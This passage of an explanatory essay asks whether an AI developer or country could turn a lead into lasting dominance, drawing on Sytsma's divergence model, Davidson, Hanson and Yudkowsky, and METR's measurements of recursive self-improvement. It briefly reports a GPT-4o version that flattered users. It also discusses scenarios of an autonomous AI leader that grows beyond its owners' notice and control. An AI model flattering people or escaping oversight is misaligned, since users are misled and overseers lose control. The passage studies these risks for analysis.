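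This resembles the network effects of social media, but the mechanism is weaker. People join Facebook because other people are on it, whereas a chatbot can be useful to someone even if nobody they know uses it. Even strong network effects don't guarantee a monopoly if people can switch easily or use several products at once. TikTok, Pinterest and YouTube, for example, all grew alongside Facebook.

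Rivals may also be able to get data without having users. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that data isn't currently a barrier, because developers can buy training data or get it from open sources. That helps rivals get started, but the leader would still have an advantage if its own users' data were better than any they could buy.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that user data is worth much. They think each additional user's data improves a model less than the last user's did, and that beyond some point more data makes the model worse. They cite a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, which OpenAI had to deal with in April 2025, as a sign of what happens when a developer trains too much on what users like.

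Their main argument is that developers now improve models by a different method, reinforcement learning. A developer gives a model hard problems with answers that a computer can check, for example in mathematics. The model makes many attempts, most of which fail. When one succeeds, the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make similar reasoning more likely. Progress depends on plenty of suitable problems, virtual environments for working on them, and rewards that favour the right behaviour. The developer's engineers build all of these, and users contribute almost nothing.

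Goldstein and Salib admit that user data could become important again as developers train models for a wider range of jobs. Training a model to do an electrician's work, for example, might require it to guide a person through real wiring jobs over video. But they note that it isn't clear whether that person would be a customer or a paid teacher. If developers have to pay for this teaching, a rival with enough money can buy it too.

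This argument is probably right about ordinary conversations. It is less convincing for AI agents that carry out long tasks for customers, because the developer can see which tasks the agents fail at and build environments for practising them. This takes far less data than the old method of training on huge amounts of text, but it still requires customers. Environments also take a lot of engineering and computing power to build and run. If environments have replaced user data as the scarce input, a leader now needs money more than users.

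### Reinvesting the income

A leader that earns more than its rivals can buy more chips and build more data centres. It can use them to train its next model and to serve more customers, both of which raise its income. This cycle stops reinforcing the lead if competition takes away the profit, or if rivals can raise as much money from other sources.

Goldstein and Salib note that the frontier companies run at a significant loss, so investors pay for most of their expansion. At the moment, investors are evidently willing to back more than one company. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic raised $30 billion. Investors might stop backing rivals if they became convinced that only the leader would ever earn the money back, and their belief that the lead would last could then help it last.

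Competition could also keep profits very low for a long time. Goldstein and Salib imagine the world economy growing by 10% a year until 2045. By then, four AI companies have automated about 6% of it, and each has $10 trillion in annual revenue. But competition has cut their profit margins to around 1%, about the same as American grocers', so each makes only $100 billion in profit. That is a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profits are today. Such a company couldn't finance much expansion from profits and would be a mediocre investment. But it would still spend nearly $10 trillion a year, largely on energy and computing power, so it would control an enormous amount of hardware.

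A state-run project doesn't need profits, because the government can fund it by taxing the whole economy. If AI makes the economy grow faster, tax revenue also grows faster, and the government can spend more on chips. The reinvestment loop can therefore work for a country even if competition has stopped it from working for any company there.

### RAND's model of a widening gap

Sytsma modeled loops of this kind with equations to find out when they overcome the forces that help followers catch up. His model, which RAND published in February 2026, has a leader and a follower, each an economy or a bloc of countries. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology (x), how widely they deploy it (z), and the hardware available to run it (h). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the two are level.

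The leader begins with a head start of between 3 and 24 months, during which its advantages grow for reasons outside the model. Once the head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the gaps change as follows, where x′ and z′ are their yearly rates of change:

x′ = a·x + β·z

z′ = ρ·x + d·z

The number a is the technology gap's effect on itself. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if better AI speeds up the leader's own research, as in recursive self-improvement. The number β measures how much the leader learns from deploying its AI more widely, and ρ measures the extent to which better technology helps it deploy more. Sytsma assumes that d, the deployment gap's effect on itself, is always negative, because markets fill up and followers adopt the technology later.

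Both gaps shrink back to zero if two conditions hold:

a + d < 0

a·d > β·ρ

The first condition fails if the technology gap reinforces itself strongly enough to outweigh the decay of the deployment gap. The second requires the product of the two rates of decay to exceed the product of the two cross-effects. It can fail even if each gap would shrink on its own.

For example, let a = −0.14 and d = −0.10. Each gap would shrink on its own, with the technology gap halving in about five years and the deployment gap in about seven. The sum is −0.24, so the first condition holds. The product is 0.014, so the pair diverges if β·ρ is greater than 0.014.

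Suppose β and ρ are both 0.10, so their product is 0.010, and both gaps start at 1. In the first year, the technology gap loses 0.14 by decay and regains 0.10 from deployment, so it shrinks. The deployment gap loses 0.10 and regains 0.10, so it stays level at first, then shrinks as the technology gap does. If β and ρ are both 0.15, their product is 0.0225. The technology gap then loses 0.14 and gains 0.15, while the deployment gap loses 0.10 and gains 0.15. Both grow, and each makes the other grow faster. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. It doesn't require recursive self-improvement, and it can happen even if the follower copies the leader throughout.

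The flywheel slows down when the leader runs out of hardware. In that case a third equation comes into play:

h′ = μ·y + c·h

Here y is the gap in income, μ is the rate at which extra income turns into extra hardware, and c is the rate at which a hardware lead decays, which Sytsma takes to be negative. The leader can now learn only from what its hardware allows it to deploy. If investment responds quickly to productivity and a is negative, the system diverges when β·μ > a·(c + μ). With a = −0.14, c = −0.20 and μ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.021, so the gap widens if β is above 0.42. A hardware shortage holds back the leader, but it holds back a poorer follower more if the leader can buy more hardware faster. A slow investment response delays the income gap but can't prevent it when hardware is plentiful.

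The dispute over user data matters because both ways of diverging without self-reinforcing technology depend on β. If Goldstein and Salib are right that developers learn almost nothing from deployment, β is close to zero, and both the flywheel and the reinvestment loop stop. But Sytsma left out any direct effect of hardware on technology for simplicity. In his equations, extra chips improve AI only by letting the leader deploy more of it, whereas real developers also use chips to train models and run experiments. With that effect included, reinvestment could widen the gap even if user data were worthless.

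### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with 500 for each combination of head start (four sizes) and investment speed (fast or slow). He paid particular attention to runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for all 20 years to reach that ratio.

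Between 40% and 60% of the runs reached the hundredfold gap, depending on the combination. About a fifth converged. The rest were diverging, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how many runs converged, but it affected how far the others diverged. With fast investment, 46% of runs reached the hundredfold gap after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year one.

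Of the 2,024 runs that reached dominance, 96% involved a self-reinforcing technology gap. The other 82 reached it through accumulation alone, 80 by reinvesting in hardware and only 2 through the flywheel. Sytsma's summary of the work gives a median time of about 10 years for the self-reinforcing runs, though some took only three, and about 14.5 years for the rest.

These percentages depend as much on the parameter ranges as on the equations. Sytsma drew *a* from between −0.30 and 0.50, so technology was self-reinforcing from the outset in about five eighths of the runs. Roughly 78% of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the runs in which the technology gap shrank on its own. The 5% figure is therefore the more relevant one for anyone who doubts that AI progress will reinforce itself.

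The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that six months of improvement in AI software is equivalent to doubling computing power, and assumed that automated research would make this improvement four times as fast. He then assumed that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader instead of spreading to the follower. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2.

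He drew β and ρ from between 0 and 1, and acknowledges that they have no empirical precedent. That range favors divergence. In the worked example above, a random pair from it would exceed the threshold of 0.014 about 93% of the time. Even so, flywheels rarely produced a hundredfold gap, because growing deployment soon reached the limits of the hardware.

Sytsma also tested ways the follower could respond. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips, making it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and government purchasing rules to try to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The follower starts responding when the leader is five times as rich and continues until year 20.

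| Countermeasure | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, accumulation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

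When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in the self-reinforcing runs and 6.9 years in the other runs. If the follower acted early, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in the self-reinforcing runs, twice as many as when the follower started at a fivefold gap.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but the accumulation-driven runs support this less clearly. In those runs, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it worked three times as often as weak denial. The percentages in the last column are rough because there are only about 80 such runs.

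The poor results against self-reinforcing technology are largely due to how he set up the test. Strong denial lowers a by only 0.06, while a can be as high as 0.50, so in most of these runs a stays well above zero and the gap keeps reinforcing itself. A measure that cut much deeper into the leader's research might do better, but he didn't test one.

The equations are also linear, so the gap's effect on its own growth stays proportional to its size, however large the gap becomes. In practice, a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, fewer runs would diverge, and those that did would end at a very large but finite gap. That change could matter a lot, since cheap imitation is the main reason to expect followers to keep up.

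The model has only two blocs, so the follower has no potential allies and no third country trades with both. It also assumes that AI can do any work a person can and that people remain in control of it, so it doesn't apply to an autonomous AI leader. Nor does it transfer easily to a developer that sells AI, because the model's leader is a whole economy that invests between 0.3% and 10% of its output in AI hardware. It best fits a state-run project whose government can direct the country's investment.

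Finally, the model measures income, not power. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage doesn't mean the leader can force anyone to do anything, and that it needn't be permanent. Still, if the leader had a hundred times the follower's income and spent 10% of it on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

### From economic size to dominance

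In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls his conclusions tentative and doesn't consider whether other countries would use force to stop the growing country.

When all countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Its growth rate would therefore rise with the size of its economy. He notes that most economists don't expect such an acceleration.

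He illustrates the idea with a formula in which output at time t depends on starting output Y0 and a constant k:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of the world economy and the rest of the world with 40%, and k is set so that the leading bloc's output would become infinite after 30 years. No real economy can do that, so the formula can hold only until some limit takes over. The leader has 67% of world output after 15 years, 86% after 27 years, and 97% after 29.5 years. Most of the change comes in the last few years, when the leader is growing extremely fast. Davidson says output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it.

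Trade is the first difficulty. If countries trade freely, the trading bloc grows as a whole, and a country with 25% of world output would lose to the other 75% if they traded among themselves. So the leader needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might get there through its lead in AI. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he reckons that a similar rise would take the United States from 25% to about 70%, which works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

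No country makes everything it needs, either. Without the Dutch company ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that make advanced chips. Davidson replies that a leader with over half of world output could survive a break in trade even if everyone's output fell to a third, because it would still be ahead and still growing faster. An economy that doubles every year will soon make up for a temporary loss. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate terms that let it keep outgrowing its partners.

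A bloc that outgrew everyone else might also set a bad precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal players leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and anyone who foresees this may refuse to join the 51. Davidson thinks a common ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country wouldn't have this problem because its government could prevent a breakaway.

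The objection he takes most seriously is that technology spreads. He expects AI companies to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. American AI systems might show German workers how to build robots with German machines, and those robots could then build more robots in Germany. The United States could forbid such sales, but it would give up income, and Chinese companies might make the sales instead. Rivalry among American companies would also make the ban harder to maintain.

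So Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips. He also considers a small group seizing power in the leading country. He thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, but still finds the possibility "strikingly plausible".

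A developer that sells abroad earns the money for its next data centre by giving foreigners access to its technology, and they use that access to catch up. To outgrow the rest of the world, a leader would have to give up some of those sales and find the money elsewhere.

Davidson also considers a route to dominance that depends less on keeping technology secret. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of resources in space could dwarf every economy that stayed on Earth. But if each country could claim a share in proportion to its size, the leader would only keep the advantage it already had. It would become dominant this way only if the largest country could take nearly all of the resources, and Davidson doesn't know whether it could.

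How hard it would be to keep research secret depends on who does it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems had taken over the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could get a job doing the work. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

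## When the leader improves its own capabilities

A leading AI system can write code for its successor, run experiments and suggest what to try next, so a developer with a capability lead also has better means of extending it. Nokia's phones, by contrast, did little to help its engineers design the next model. The feedback loops through sales and investment depend on people buying the product or paying taxes, but a developer can keep using its AI to build better AI without either, for as long as its chips and electricity last.

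### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky by describing a company that tries to grow by improving its own capabilities. In their collected posts, he observed that some tools help improve other tools, which may then help improve the original ones. When this cycle is short and the help is strong, the tools may improve together very quickly. These bursts usually end soon, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

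Robin Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that thinks it has found a set of tools ready for a burst of mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It doesn't plan to stop until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and to say what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

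The closest real case he knew was a group led by Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. If a head start in self-improving tools could put a small team far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team should have been a good candidate. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

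Hanson doubted that it would have helped Engelbart much to travel forward in time and see a demonstration of modern tools. Besides key ideas, most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use them. A company that keeps its tools to itself gives up most of that help.

Eleven days later, Yudkowsky gave a different explanation in a post that called Engelbart "insufficiently recursive". The tools made it easier to type and rearrange text, but they didn't improve the brains that came up with the ideas. If Engelbart expected to make writers 20% more productive but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort goes into working with a typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Yudkowsky compared this to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If a programmer runs it on its own source code, it may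 become 50% faster, but the faster version is no better at finding improvements, so the gain comes only once.

He also asked how much of a team's progress comes from the team itself. If a team makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. Years later, Kokotajlo's correction about public research relied on the same point.

Hanson wondered why Yudkowsky called only changes to the mind recursive, when many innovations have widened the range of things that people can improve. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how much of an improvement could go into making further improvements. He expressed this as k, the symbol in nuclear physics for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out.

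Yudkowsky's explanation is a good reason to treat an AI that does research differently from a mouse, since improving the AI also improves the thinking itself. But it doesn't refute Hanson's explanation, and there is recent evidence that AI progress does consist of many small insights, at least on a small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 steps made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% per step. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each 1% speed-up took people roughly 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. AI agents had so far made only small contributions.

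But unlike Engelbart, a developer that can run thousands of copies of a capable model might be able to produce small insights in-house, without relying on a community.

### When self-improvement widens a lead

Whether a self-improving leader pulls away from its rivals depends on how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. A simple growth law shows the difference:

dA/dt = c·A^φ

Here A is a project's capability and c represents the resources it puts into research. The exponent φ is roughly the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when capability rises by 1%. Suppose two isolated projects have the same c and φ, and the follower is half a year behind.

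If φ is below 1, percentage growth slows as capability grows, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's tends to 1. If φ is 1, both capabilities grow exponentially and the ratio stays the same. If φ is above 1, percentage growth accelerates until the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, and the ratio grows without bound as the leader approaches that date.

For φ = 2, the solution is A = 1/(c·τ), where τ is the number of years left before the curve diverges. The follower always has half a year more left than the leader, so the ratio is:

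(τ + 0.5) / τ

The table compares three values of φ, with all three pairs of projects starting at a ratio of 1.25.

| Years until the leader's curve diverges in the φ = 2 case | Ratio if φ = 0.5 | Ratio if φ = 1 | Ratio if φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 6 |

The lead in clock time stays at six months, as with Kokotajlo's two cars, but with φ = 2 that lead eventually amounts to far more progress.

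Even if φ is above 1, a breakaway could be years away. The time until the curve diverges is 1/((φ − 1)·g), where g is the current growth rate. If capability is tripling every year, g is about 1.1, so divergence takes about 11 months if φ = 2 but about nine years if φ = 1.1.

The current leader could still lose. If φ = 2 and the leader's curve is two years from diverging, a follower that puts over 25% more resources into research than the leader will overtake it before either curve diverges. If the follower waits until the leader has only 0.1 years left, it needs more than six times the leader's resources. A government that started late could therefore overtake a leading company, but only if it committed the resources early enough.

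Limits on chips, electricity and experiment time would make this law break down before infinity, as Davidson's formula for a growing country also would. The projects would also stop being isolated if one copied the other or both needed the same scarce inputs. The ratio of 6 depends on the law still holding five weeks before the end, and it may well have failed by then.

### How strong the loop is

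*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI research has crossed the corresponding threshold. It measures technology by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of given ability. The paper calls progress self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of computing power.

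In ordinary industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, they report that the exponent φ is well below 1. Steady progress there has required ever more research effort. In AI research, better algorithms also produce a better model, which can then help find better algorithms. This loop raises φ, but perhaps not above 1, since the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the models' ability to find them. Progress could therefore slow down even if AI did all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues reject the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 inference that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

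They write the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three numbers, which can be labelled r, e and m:

r·e·m > 1

The return to research, r, is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets r at 1. How strongly better algorithms raise a model's capability is m, which the paper estimates at about 6.5 using Epoch AI's capabilities index. The third number, e, is how much a more capable model increases the effective amount of research, and it is the hardest to measure. For the product of the three to exceed 1, e must be greater than 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

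Cunningham and colleagues use AI engineers' reports of their own productivity to estimate that the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents came into use, which makes the product about 0.6. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. If discoveries are proportional to research effort, φ is about 0.6 by their numbers, so two isolated projects half a year apart would slowly become more alike.

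A different estimate of r could reverse that conclusion. One study they cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the authors call the paper's calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

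The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker than Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he calculates that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas their figures imply about 1.7 times. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam's reasons are that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process and that further progress requires exponentially more computing power and money. Noahpinion also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

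The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes for the opposing view, compares AI research to mathematics. Within a few years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems, partly by persistently trying many approaches, and he expects the same method to work on AI itself. However, ideas in AI research are often harder to check, because testing a new model design may require an expensive training run, while a computer can check a finished proof with little computation.

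The loop may also be strong for a while and then weaken. People often observe that AI agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) responds by comparing an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. If years of human research have left many easy improvements untried, progress will speed up while agents work through them. It will then slow down again unless newer agents can make the harder improvements.

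Agents may also be good at improving only some parts of a system. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing power, half for each of two processes, and AI cuts the computing power one of them needs by a factor of 100. The total falls to 50.5 units. Further improvements to that process can't bring the total below 50 until the other improves too. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. For a lead of a few months, a growth spurt could matter as much as a permanent change, if the leader has one before its rivals do.

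A strong loop might also improve only the abilities that AI research needs. In *The Goodhart Singularity: Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, Reed (2026) argues that an AI can't become good at solving problems without access to a source of those problems. He thinks the only source is slow and expensive interaction with the real world. Like Hanson's explanation of Engelbart's failure, this implies that a developer loses something by keeping its system to itself. But it may lose little in fields where a computer can generate and check the problems, such as software and many kinds of hacking, and some of those fields matter in a conflict.

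### What the companies' own data show

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Most of it is therefore self-reported. For example, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research in August, by the company's own rating.

That month, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained twofold acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He also cites a figure of about 1.7 from the card for one of the company's Haiku models.

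A newer estimate from METR is higher. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Human researchers still controlled the process and mostly used AI as an assistant. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress.

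This outside analysis uses scores from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which include models Anthropic hasn't released. Those models affect the result. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Outsiders can't easily check the data or the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

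Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the work. Shortly before METR's findings came out, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by 15 July, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

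The pace of progress can double without a self-sustaining loop. Suppose k is 0.5, and people and computing power produce 100 units of progress by themselves. Better models then add 50 units, the improvements from those add 25, and so on, for a total of 200. The pace eventually doubles and then stops accelerating, as long as the number of researchers and the supply of computing power keep growing at their old rates.

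In general, the pace rises by a factor of 1/(1 − k). The product r·e·m corresponds to k, so Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.6 would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast. A speed-up of 1.9 times requires a k of only about 0.47, even if AI caused all of it. METR's finding is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, but doesn't confirm it, because a loop that had just become self-sustaining would look much the same at first. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but we can't tell from the present speed whether it will.

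Individual staff report a much larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet overall progress had not quite doubled in speed. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the polls concern the newest model and the benchmark trend covers a year. AI may also speed up only some of the work. If half of a job becomes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the whole job becomes only about 1.85 times as fast. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

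People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overrated their gains from AI. Yudkowsky's typewriter example has the same structure, with a large gain in the visible part of the work and a smaller gain overall.

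Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines what AI does on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that it handles much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts had implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same detail. He and METR may both be right, because he measures how much AI can do alone, while METR measures how fast a company moves when people and AI work together. UberTool would have needed only the combined effort to speed up, whereas an autonomous AI leader would depend on what AI can do alone.

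### Whether rivals have the same loop

Even a loop that doesn't sustain itself can make a lead worth more. If both projects speed up equally, a half-year lead stays at half a year but contains more progress. If only the leader speeds up, to 1.9 times the follower's pace, a half-year lead grows to 1.4 years of the follower's work after a year. Whether rivals also have the loop may matter more for the lead than whether φ is above 1.

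At least one of Anthropic's rivals also seems to have coding agents that its researchers find worth using. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI that shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August, though it doesn't measure what the agents achieved. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that in November OpenAI published a record of how its pretraining had improved over time and called on other developers to do the same. Comparable records from several companies would help to show whether one was speeding up more than the rest.

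The methods that speed up research can also leak. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He also mentioned commercial reasons for the redactions. If he is right about the roadmap, a rival that learned Anthropic's methods could speed up its own self-improvement, so secrecy would protect the leader's advantage in speed as well as its past discoveries.

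A developer that sells its research tools eventually lets its rivals use them too. In Yudkowsky's account, a company like UberTool could either use its product to boost its own people or sell it and boost many others. An AI company can use a model internally first and sell it later. The models behind the acceleration that METR described were unreleased, and Anthropic had finished training them between July and October. In the months before such a model goes on sale, the company can keep the boost for its own people. The length of that delay affects how much of the loop's benefit the leader keeps.

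A state-run project could keep its models in-house indefinitely. It would lose the small insights that come from outside users, unless its own agencies were a good enough substitute.

Hanson later set out what a small AI venture would need in order to outgrow the rest of the world. The venture would have to prevent others from using its key innovation during the period of explosive growth, and its system would have to manage enormous problems of internal coordination. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes these conditions and replies that a superintelligent AI could build a highly productive economy of its own from scratch, whatever the human economy looked like. But an AI that can do this has already pulled far ahead. A commenter made a similar objection, that the AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. During that early growth, the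 leader still depends on secrecy, and its rivals still have time to respond.

### Which firms offer evidence

Few of the firms in either argument from business greatly improved their own ability to improve. Kodak's film didn't help invent better film, and Xerox's copiers didn't design copiers. Their decline shows how a leader can lose customers, but neither it nor the persistence of a firm that relies on network effects can show what happens when the product takes over the research.

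The computer industry is a better comparison, because engineers have long used computers to design chips and write software. Yudkowsky conceded that no company or country had turned an early lead in computing into compounding growth and then world domination. The low exponents in Cunningham and colleagues' review also suggest that such a lead would not compound. On this evidence alone, a self-improving leader's proportional advantage over its rivals should shrink.

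An industry can still speed up when ideas are getting harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can accelerate if more people work in parallel and share methods and results, so that each person repeats less of what others have done. Rivals can use shared results too, so this kind of acceleration doesn't favour the leader the way a private loop does.

All these industries relied on human researchers, whose basic mental abilities stayed the same while their tools improved. Their history provides good evidence of how quickly ideas become harder to find, but little evidence about the other part of φ, the extra research that a more capable AI can do. The comparison with business is therefore most useful for a developer whose people still make the most important contributions, as they did at Anthropic in late 2026, according to McCandlish's account of METR's findings.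 It becomes less useful as AI takes over those contributions, and business history has no precedent for an autonomous AI leader that does all its own research.

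## Limits inside the organisation and in its supply chain

Even if scale, income and better tools all help a leading firm grow, its organisation and suppliers can limit that growth. Large firms become slow and hard to manage, and some delay a better product because it would compete with one they already sell. They also depend on other firms for most of what they use. Some of these limits, but not all, would weaken if copies of one AI system did most of the work.

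### Why one firm doesn't do everything

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) observed that using a market has costs. A buyer often can't say in advance exactly what it will want, so it hires people and tells them later. Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all production if organising work inside a firm saves such costs.

Coase's main answer was that directing people also costs something, and that each additional transaction costs more to organise as the firm grows. Managers of a larger firm also make more mistakes about where to use its people and equipment. So a firm expands until organising one more transaction costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm. Coase expected efficiency to fall faster if the work was more varied or spread over more locations, or if prices were more likely to change. Inventions such as the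 telephone made distant work easier to direct, and so made firms larger.

Managers and staff have their own aims, which creates another cost. A manager may hide bad news or fight for a bigger department, and the owner has to pay for supervision that never fully works. Economists call this the principal-agent problem.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that many industries would favour ever larger companies, but that coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved and eventually cancel the advantage. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to agree, while a thousand form nearly half a million.

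### An organisation of copies

Dai then imagines a company whose workers are all AGIs (AI systems with general abilities like a person's) that try to do what the chief executive wants. Copies with the same goals could trust information from one another, so the company would save most of what firms now spend on supervision and internal bargaining, and could grow much larger. Looking only at efficiency, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. He thinks some countries may put all their productive resources under a single AGI to outcompete the rest.

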